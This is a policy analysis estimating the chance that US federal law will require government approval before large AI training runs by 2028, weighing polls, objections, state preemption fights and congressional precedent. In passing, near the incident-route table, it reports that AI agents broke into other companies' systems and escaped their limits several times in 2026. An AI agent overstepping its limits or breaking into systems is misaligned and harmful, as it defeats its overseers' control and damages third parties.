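Several candidates who had campaigned for stricter AI rules won in November. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California. William Lawrence won one in Michigan after calling for a pause on AI development, and El-Sayed won his Senate race there. In Utah, the Republican author of the bill that the White House had opposed beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. These results don't isolate the effect of AI policy, because candidates campaign on many subjects and the November winners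 were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats. They do show that candidates can favour strict rules, or even a pause, and still win despite the committees' spending.

The polls are hard to interpret. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the 56 per cent may include people who are worried about their electricity bills but have no opinion on training runs. Data centres are clearly unpopular. Gallup found in March that seven in ten people opposed having one built locally, and in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting them. A poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago found 53 per cent extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 per cent a year earlier.

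Most Americans also support more regulation of AI when asked about it directly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Neither question mentioned permission to train. A fair question would describe the likely delay and be about whether the government should be able to hold up a company's training run before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Support would probably be lower with that wording, but there is no good evidence of how much lower.

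### Testing the objections

#### Losing ground to China

Johnson put the argument most bluntly in September, when he rejected an emergency session of Congress. He warned that the United States would "lose the race to China" and that this would endanger all Americans, the Los Angeles Times reported. An American approval requirement would not bind a Chinese developer using its own computers, so any delay would slow only American developers.

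The size of the loss depends on the length of the delay. Epoch's central estimate is that the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 14 per cent a month. A developer that always started a month late would therefore be using about 12 per cent less computation at any given time than it otherwise could. That is a real handicap, but a developer can avoid most of it by filing early. An indefinite pause would set a developer back much further, because the gap would widen every month.

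Chip policy may matter more to the race with China than a 30-day review would. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records show that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If those chips matched the ones in the earlier example, they would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000, each able to complete a run above 10^26 FLOP in about a month. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. Still, an administration willing to sell China that much computing power has a weak basis for arguing that a 30-day review at home would decide the race.

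Supporters of a pause mostly accept that the United States cannot pause alone for long. Their bill would direct the new department to help seek international agreements, and Sanders compares the task with President Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without such an agreement. These opponents have the stronger argument about an indefinite pause, but that does not mean a short review must wait for a treaty.

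#### Protecting the largest companies

Critics say big companies like licensing because it keeps small rivals out. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made a related argument against differing state laws when he told the House that "deep-pocketed" technology companies cope with them best (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). A single federal approval requirement would remove that problem, but newcomers would still have less evidence to show reviewers than established companies have.

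The cost of filing is unlikely to be the main barrier. Renting enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million at the price given earlier, so an application that cost $3 million to prepare would add around 2 per cent. Delay and uncertainty could do more harm, especially to a company that must persuade investors to pay for chips before it knows whether it will be allowed to use them.

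The industry's behaviour also fits poorly with this objection. If approval clearly protected the leading companies, they would have good reason to lobby for it. Instead, Altman called prior approval disastrous in 2025, and trade groups whose members include large technology companies have backed audits combined with limits on state law. The companies may have misjudged their interests, or they may fear an unfriendly regulator more than a new competitor.

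#### Political favouritism

Both sides cite the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. Opponents say the administration took the company's newest models away from every customer without giving specific reasons, while it was already fighting the company in court. They ask why Congress would give the same officials power over training. Supporters point out that the Commerce Secretary acted without any approval law, and that a statute could have required him to explain his decision.

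The FRONTIER Act would set such limits. An emergency order would have to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and could then go to court. Section 8 would also become the "exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under these rules, Commerce would have had to connect the June jailbreak to a possible disaster, which would have been difficult if Anthropic was right that other public models could produce the same results.

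Section 8's protection has a gap. Lutnick's letter relied partly on the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence users, and a Secretary who cited only that risk could argue that Section 8 did not apply. A law meant to prevent a repeat of June should cover any order that stops the training or use of a frontier model, whatever the stated reason.

No procedure can make the decision-maker impartial. The Commerce Secretary would also appoint the under secretary who runs the FRONTIER Act's system, and the Senate would not vote on the appointment. House Democrats are now investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about an Nvidia customer suspected of chip smuggling. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever the inquiry finds, it shows how much could depend on one official.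 The risk of favouritism is the most serious of these objections, but it is a stronger argument against giving officials open-ended discretion than against a short waiting period in which they can refuse only on listed grounds.

#### Open models

An approval requirement for training would treat open and closed developers alike at first, because neither has a finished model to publish. Reviewers would find it harder to set conditions for a company that plans to publish its weights, because it cannot promise to withdraw a dangerous model later, as a company that keeps its weights private can. Officials would probably ask the open developer for more evidence, and if they asked for too much, they would in effect ban large open models.

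The FRONTIER Act is less strict. A developer that released a model's weights might have to publish a new report on the model but would not need permission. However, an emergency order could do little about weights already in circulation. A workable compromise would be to approve the training run without deciding whether the weights can be released, and to require a separate notice before their release. University groups and small companies that train below the threshold would need neither approval nor notice.

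#### Whether audits and liability would be enough

A good auditor with continuing access can see how a developer behaves after a training run begins, which is a clear advantage of audits. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers unredacted records "at any time" and allow fines for violations. Its weakness is that the Secretary could not suspend a run under Section 8 if a verifier decided that a company's safeguards were inadequate but no disaster was imminent. A hold for broken containment, like the one proposed earlier for a training law, would fix this weakness.

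Auditors also have to be independent of the companies that pay them, so the bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report from Congress's audit office on whether the auditors are independent. The June draft, by contrast, would have made auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An immune auditor could still lose its licence, but it would have less reason to be careful.

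Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm without requiring officials to understand its plans. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, and Trahan has one with a similar aim. Liability works well when a company can afford to pay for the damage it causes. If a company worth $50 billion caused $100 billion of damage, its victims would go unpaid for at least half of what it owed them, and its owners would lose at most the value of the company. Requiring insurance would help if insurers could price the risk.

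For someone who expects AI accidents to do serious but limited damage, audits and liability are probably enough, since they avoid most of the delay and political risk of requiring approval. They are poor protection against an irreversible disaster. The two sides disagree more about how likely such a disaster is, and how early in training it could happen, than about any detail of the bills.

### The fight over state laws

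Any federal deal also has to settle which state laws remain in force. Much of the industry wants Congress to use preemption, its power to displace state law, on AI. In 2025 Cruz led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the measure from a budget bill. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

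In December 2025 Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to challenge them and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Obernolte, usually an ally of the industry on this question, took a softer position the next month. He said there should be "a federal lane" and "a state lane", according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

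His draft with Trahan in June tried to draw that line with a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. It still drew wide criticism. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said it could not be the basis for a productive discussion. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

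The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption clause to cover only new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan narrowed it again with "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace only weaker state rules. Broadband Breakfast asked whether this would leave companies with the same patchwork they have now. Much of it would remain, because a company would have to follow the federal rule everywhere and a stricter rule in any state that had one.

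If Congress overrode state AI laws, the federal budget would be roughly $600 billion better off by the end of 2035, according to an estimate by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he expects, so more than nine-tenths of the estimate depends on one forecast by an interested party. The industry's underlying complaint, that AI rules are not uniform across states, is better supported. In the same analysis, he counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

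That pressure is likely to grow. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Companies could soon face stricter state laws and may concede more to get a uniform national rule, as the chemical industry did in 2016. But each side wants the other to concede first. Companies would accept firmer federal duties in return for full preemption of state laws, while many Democrats think full preemption is too much to concede for anything the present administration would enforce.

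Training approval could become part of such a bargain because the states have mostly not regulated it. The leading state laws require safety plans, reports and audits, and Congress could reserve approval of training runs to the federal government without cancelling any of those laws. The FRONTIER Act does not clearly do this, because its list of three subjects closed to state regulation omits permission to train. A state might argue that it could still require its own approval. If a large state did require it, developers would have a strong reason to ask Congress for a single federal procedure.

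## Estimating the chance of enactment by 2028

A requirement for federal approval before large AI training runs has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming law by the end of 2028, and less than a 1 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Both figures are judgements that depend on how many votes a bill would need, what President Trump would sign, how often Congress passes laws of this kind, and whether a serious accident changes the politics first.

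### The calendar and the votes

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed expire then. The 120th sits until 3 January 2029, but its last few weeks may be too late to pass a bill the president opposes. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns for good before the ten days run out, the president can block the bill by not signing it. To keep the option of an override, Congress would have to send the president the bill by about mid-December 2028.

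Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats and will control 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans will hold 175 House seats if they win both Louisiana run-offs on 12 December, which seems likely. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican help. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans there. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. For that, Democrats would need 30 House Republicans, about one in six, and 11 Republican senators, one in four.

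Those figures assume that every Democrat votes yes, which is optimistic. On 20 November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for data centres and energy projects by 62 to 33, with only 14 Democrats and one independent in favour, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026). Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). Senators had introduced it only in September, so Congress can evidently find 60 votes for a disputed bill and finish it within three months. But the president wants the construction that this law speeds up, and he would have less reason to support an approval requirement that slows down an industry he wants to protect.

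A bill must usually get through committee before it reaches either floor. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and a training bill would probably go there too. The House Science Committee would have grounds to review any part that dealt with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Saxena reports that Obernolte and Trahan split up their June draft because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. According to the Associated Press, senators have discussed a new committee to handle AI regulation but have not decided whether to create one.

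AI legislation also has to compete with other priorities for Congress's time. House Democrats plan to spend their first 100 days on living costs and on investigating the administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Senator Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, has named the effect of data centres on energy bills as a priority. Trahan's priorities are independent evaluation of models and liability for the harm they cause. None of these plans includes a requirement for federal approval before training.

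Two procedural shortcuts offer limited help. Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but Senate rules confine them to spending and revenue, so an approval requirement would probably not qualify. Supporters could instead attach the requirement to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Congress used a similar approach in April 2024, when it added a bill requiring the sale of TikTok to a foreign aid package and passed it seven weeks after members had introduced it. The president would have to veto the whole package to block the approval requirement, but that might not deter Trump, who vetoed the defence bill in December 2020. Congress overrode that veto but none of the other nine from his first term.

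### What the president might sign

Trump's position has softened since September, but it is unclear by how much. On 14 September he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). After his party lost both chambers of Congress, he told Politico that he did not want to spend two years "vetoing everything", according to AP's *Democratic sweep of Congress ushers in a new era* (2026).

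Trump's latest statement came in a *60 Minutes* interview, which *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported on 9 November. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was open to working with Democrats on them, but he did not want rules that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He could sign an incident-reporting law without contradicting any of this, but a law that let officials delay an American training run is close to what he said he did not want.

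His advisers give little reason to expect more. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, rejected a pause on 30 September and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, Asianet Newsable reported. Trump also believes that AI drives the stock market. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). A similar fall during a debate on training approval would give him another reason to refuse.

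The commentator Bill O'Reilly said in early December that he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law regulating AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). This is one man's guess about AI laws in general, so it deserves little weight in predicting whether Trump would veto a measure as strong as required federal approval for training runs.

### How often Congress passes AI laws

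Members of the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024) introduced about 16,000 bills, of which 274, or fewer than 2 per cent, became law. The Brennan Center for Justice counted more than 150 AI bills in that Congress, none of which became law on its own. The previous Congress had enacted at least two AI measures, one to train federal purchasing staff and another, inside a defence bill, on how agencies use AI, but neither restricted what private developers could build.

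The 119th Congress has done slightly more. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. But the bills split from the Obernolte-Trahan draft stalled after committee. "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet," Representative Sam Liccardo said in mid-September 2026. He and 106 other Democrats had just asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

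The success rate is better measured per Congress than per bill. Many bills duplicate one another, and leaders often fold several into one law, so the rate per bill understates Congress's ability to legislate. Since 2023, two Congresses have debated regulating frontier AI, and neither has passed a general safety law for its developers. No bill requiring permission to train appears to have won a committee vote. Two cases are too few to yield a probability, but they suggest a low starting estimate.

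### How Congress has responded to shocks

Congress can move much faster after a disaster. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Act put nearly all nuclear material and production under a civilian commission, a stricter control than any proposal for training approval. President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November 2001, 69 days after the attacks of 11 September. It made the federal government responsible for screening passengers. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 also passed soon after disasters.

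Both presidents wanted a law. Truman asked Congress for an atomic commission in October 1945, and the main dispute was over how much control the military should have. The government had built the atomic industry itself, so few private companies stood to lose a business. In 2001 Bush wanted to leave more of the screening to private contractors, but he accepted the stronger version after nearly 3,000 people died. His case is more encouraging for supporters of AI training approval because it shows that a president may sign a law he thinks goes too far.

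But a list of successes is misleading because it leaves out the disasters after which Congress did little. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Democrats held the White House, a large House majority and up to 59 Senate seats. The House passed a drilling safety bill in July, but the Senate never voted on it. The administration reorganised the drilling regulator under powers it already had, which made legislation somewhat less urgent.

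The closest precedent for AI may be the May 2021 cyberattack in which criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline, causing fuel shortages across the south-eastern United States. Ten months later, Congress used a spending bill to require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The law did not require them to get approval for their computer systems. The agency in charge had not finished the rules by the end of 2025, so the main reporting requirement had not taken effect more than three and a half years after enactment.

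AI in 2026 shares some features with these cases. Agents have broken into other companies' systems, and the leading developers have warned of worse. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Congress could also start from several bills already in draft. But there has been no AI disaster with many victims, the president has not asked for a law, and supporters do not agree on a remedy. The industry is also private and very rich, unlike the atomic industry of 1946.

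### Three routes to a requirement

#### An ordinary statute

Without a severe incident, the chance of a statute is the chance that both chambers pass an approval requirement, multiplied by the chance that it then becomes law:

0.03 × 0.30 = 0.9%

A reasonable starting guess for passage was 2 per cent. The Democratic majorities and a change in what one leading developer has asked for justify raising it to 3 per cent. IBTimes UK reports that, in a November essay, Dario Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and restrictions on developing or deploying advanced models that fail safety requirements. In September he had not asked for legal limits on development. Restricting development of a model that has failed a test could pause a training run, but it would not necessarily require every developer to apply for approval before starting. Passage still looks unlikely because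 none of the Democrats' leading AI legislators has proposed an approval requirement.

The 30 per cent estimate covers the chance that Trump signs the bill, lets it become law unsigned, or vetoes it and Congress overrides him. The estimate is not lower, despite his dislike of regulation, because a bill that had won at least four Republican senators would probably contain something he wanted, such as limits on state AI laws.

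#### A statute after a severe incident

The second calculation needs four estimates. A severe incident here is one that kills people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that the public can trace to a frontier AI system. It must also happen by about mid-2028, early enough for Congress to respond.

| Estimate | Starting guess | Revised | Reason for the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe incident happens in time | 0.20 | 0.25 | Agents escaped their limits several times in 2026, though none did damage on this scale |
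| Congress passes a frontier AI safety law in response | 0.25 | 0.40 | Draft bills exist, and Congress acted within a year in 1946, 2001 and 2022 |
| The law requires approval before training | 0.20 | 0.15 | Most pending bills rely on audits, reports or emergency orders |
| The law survives the president | 0.70 | 0.70 | He would find it hard to veto a response to a disaster |

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.70 = 1.05%

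The chance of a severe incident is the hardest of these to judge, because AI agents this capable have existed for only a short time. Doubling that chance to 50 per cent would double the result to 2.1 per cent. The chance that the law would include training approval matters just as much and depends on the kind of accident. After an attack that used a released model, Congress would probably consider rules on releasing models before rules on training them.

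The two statutory routes together give a 1.95 per cent chance of enactment by the end of 2028, or about 2 per cent. A fair range is about 0.4 to 6 per cent. The low end uses more pessimistic inputs for passage and signature (0.01 × 0.20) and for the incident route (0.15 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.50), and the high end uses more generous ones (0.06 × 0.40 and 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.80).

The chance of enactment by the end of 2027 is lower, because Congress would have only a year to act and an incident would have to come sooner. The ordinary route falls to 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3 per cent, and the incident route to 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.70, or about 0.4 per cent, which gives a total of 0.7 per cent. The chance that a requirement is in force by the end of 2028, not just enacted, is about 1 per cent, because Congress would probably give the agency a year or more to prepare.

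#### A presidential order

The probability of a valid order stays separate from the total for enactment. It is the chance that Trump orders developers to get approval before large training runs, multiplied by the chance that he has the legal power to do so:

0.03 × 0.25 = 0.75%

Trump's statements justify lowering the starting guess for issuing such an order from 4 per cent to 3. The guess stays at 3 because the June export letter showed that his administration will act against a developer suddenly and on a doubtful legal basis. The 25 per cent is low because the existing statutes are a weak source of licensing power. A forecaster who also counts an order that binds developers for several months before a court strikes it down might use 60 per cent instead of 25, which gives 1.8 per cent.

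### Weaker laws are more likely

The same method gives much higher probabilities for laws that require less of developers. The ranges are wide, and the outcomes overlap because one law could produce several of them.

| Federal statute | Both chambers pass it by the end of 2028 | It then becomes law | Chance by the end of 2027 | Chance by the end of 2028 | Range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
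| Mandatory reporting of AI incidents | 50% | 70% | 15% | 35% | 20–50% |
| Mandatory testing before release | 25% | 60% | 6% | 15% | 6–27% |
| Government approval before release | 12% | 50% | 2% | 6% | 2–12% |
| Government approval before training | 4.5% | 43% | 0.7% | 2% | 0.4–6% |

Incident reporting has the best chance because people on both sides already want some form of it. The Super Intelligence Force is considering it, the FRONTIER Act would require it, and Senator Maria Cantwell included it in her AI framework, according to Crowell & Moring. The main obstacle is the dispute over state laws, which could stall a reporting bill for years if each party insisted on its own version of preemption. The administration might also decide that reports under the voluntary accord are enough.

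Hawley, a Republican, and Democrats such as Trahan support mandatory testing. It would cost developers more than reporting would, and Congress would have to pay for testers or license private ones. Requiring approval before release would go further than testing. It would suit people who worry about misuse of finished models, but the White House can already get developers to delay releases informally.

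### What forecasters and analysts have said

There appears to be no public forecasting question on whether federal law will require approval before training. Most published views on AI legislation give no probability and cover AI laws of every kind. Reuters wrote in November that any such law would face "steep odds" while Trump is president. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate", and thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states were passing their own laws.

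These views are compatible with the estimates above. A 35 per cent chance of mandatory incident reporting is high for a Congress that has passed so little on AI, and a 2 per cent chance of mandatory training approval is very low. But Mills and Purser were not predicting an approval requirement, and expecting some kind of law is not a reason to raise the 2 per cent figure.

A forecasting platform could ask: "Will a federal statute enacted by 31 December 2028 make it unlawful for a private developer to begin a training run above a stated number of FLOP until the government approves it or a waiting period ends without objection?" The resolution criteria should include the rest of the five-part test and rules for scoring near misses, such as a law that uses a training-cost trigger or one that leaves the requirement to a later regulation.

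### Events that should change the estimate

The table starts from a 2 per cent chance of enactment by the end of 2028. Each new figure is the estimated chance if nothing else has changed.

| Event | New estimate for a training approval statute |
|---|---|
| The Super Intelligence Force, due to report in February 2027, recommends only incident reporting | Still about 2%; the chance of a reporting law rises from 35% to about 50% |
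| The Force recommends approval before training | About 10% |
| A House or Senate committee approves a bill that lets officials hold a planned run | About 5%, or 8% if several Republicans vote for it |
| A severe incident in 2027, which investigators trace to a training run | About 9% |
| A severe incident in 2027 involving a released model | About 4% |
| A court rules that the June export letter was unlawful | About 2.5% |
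| A court upholds the letter | About 1.5% |
| Trump vetoes a weaker AI safety bill and Congress fails to override him | About 1% |
| Congress enacts audits and reporting but no power to stop a run | About 1% |
| No committee has held a hearing on training approval by the end of 2027 | Below 1% |

The figure for an accident during training comes from the earlier calculation, with the probability of a severe incident set to 1. Congress would be more likely to regulate training after such an accident, so the chance that the law includes approval might double to 30 per cent. The incident route then gives 1 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 8.4 per cent, and the ordinary route adds 0.9 percentage points. The same accident in the autumn of 2028 would raise the estimate much less, because Congress would have only a few weeks to respond.

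A court could rule on the export letter only if someone filed a new lawsuit. If the government lost, officials who wanted power over frontier models would have more reason to ask Congress for it. The chance of a valid presidential order would fall from 0.75 to perhaps 0.5 per cent, though a judge could strike down the letter on export-law grounds unrelated to training. If the government won, it could keep improvising and would need a statute less.

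Two dates in the coming weeks should have a limited effect on the estimate. If the Defense Production Act lapses on 11 December, the chance of a valid order drops to about 0.4 per cent until Congress renews the act, but the chance of a statute stays the same. If several signatories of the White House accord missed their 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, Democrats would have a good argument that voluntary promises do not work. They would probably use it to demand compulsory audits, so the estimate for training approval would barely change.
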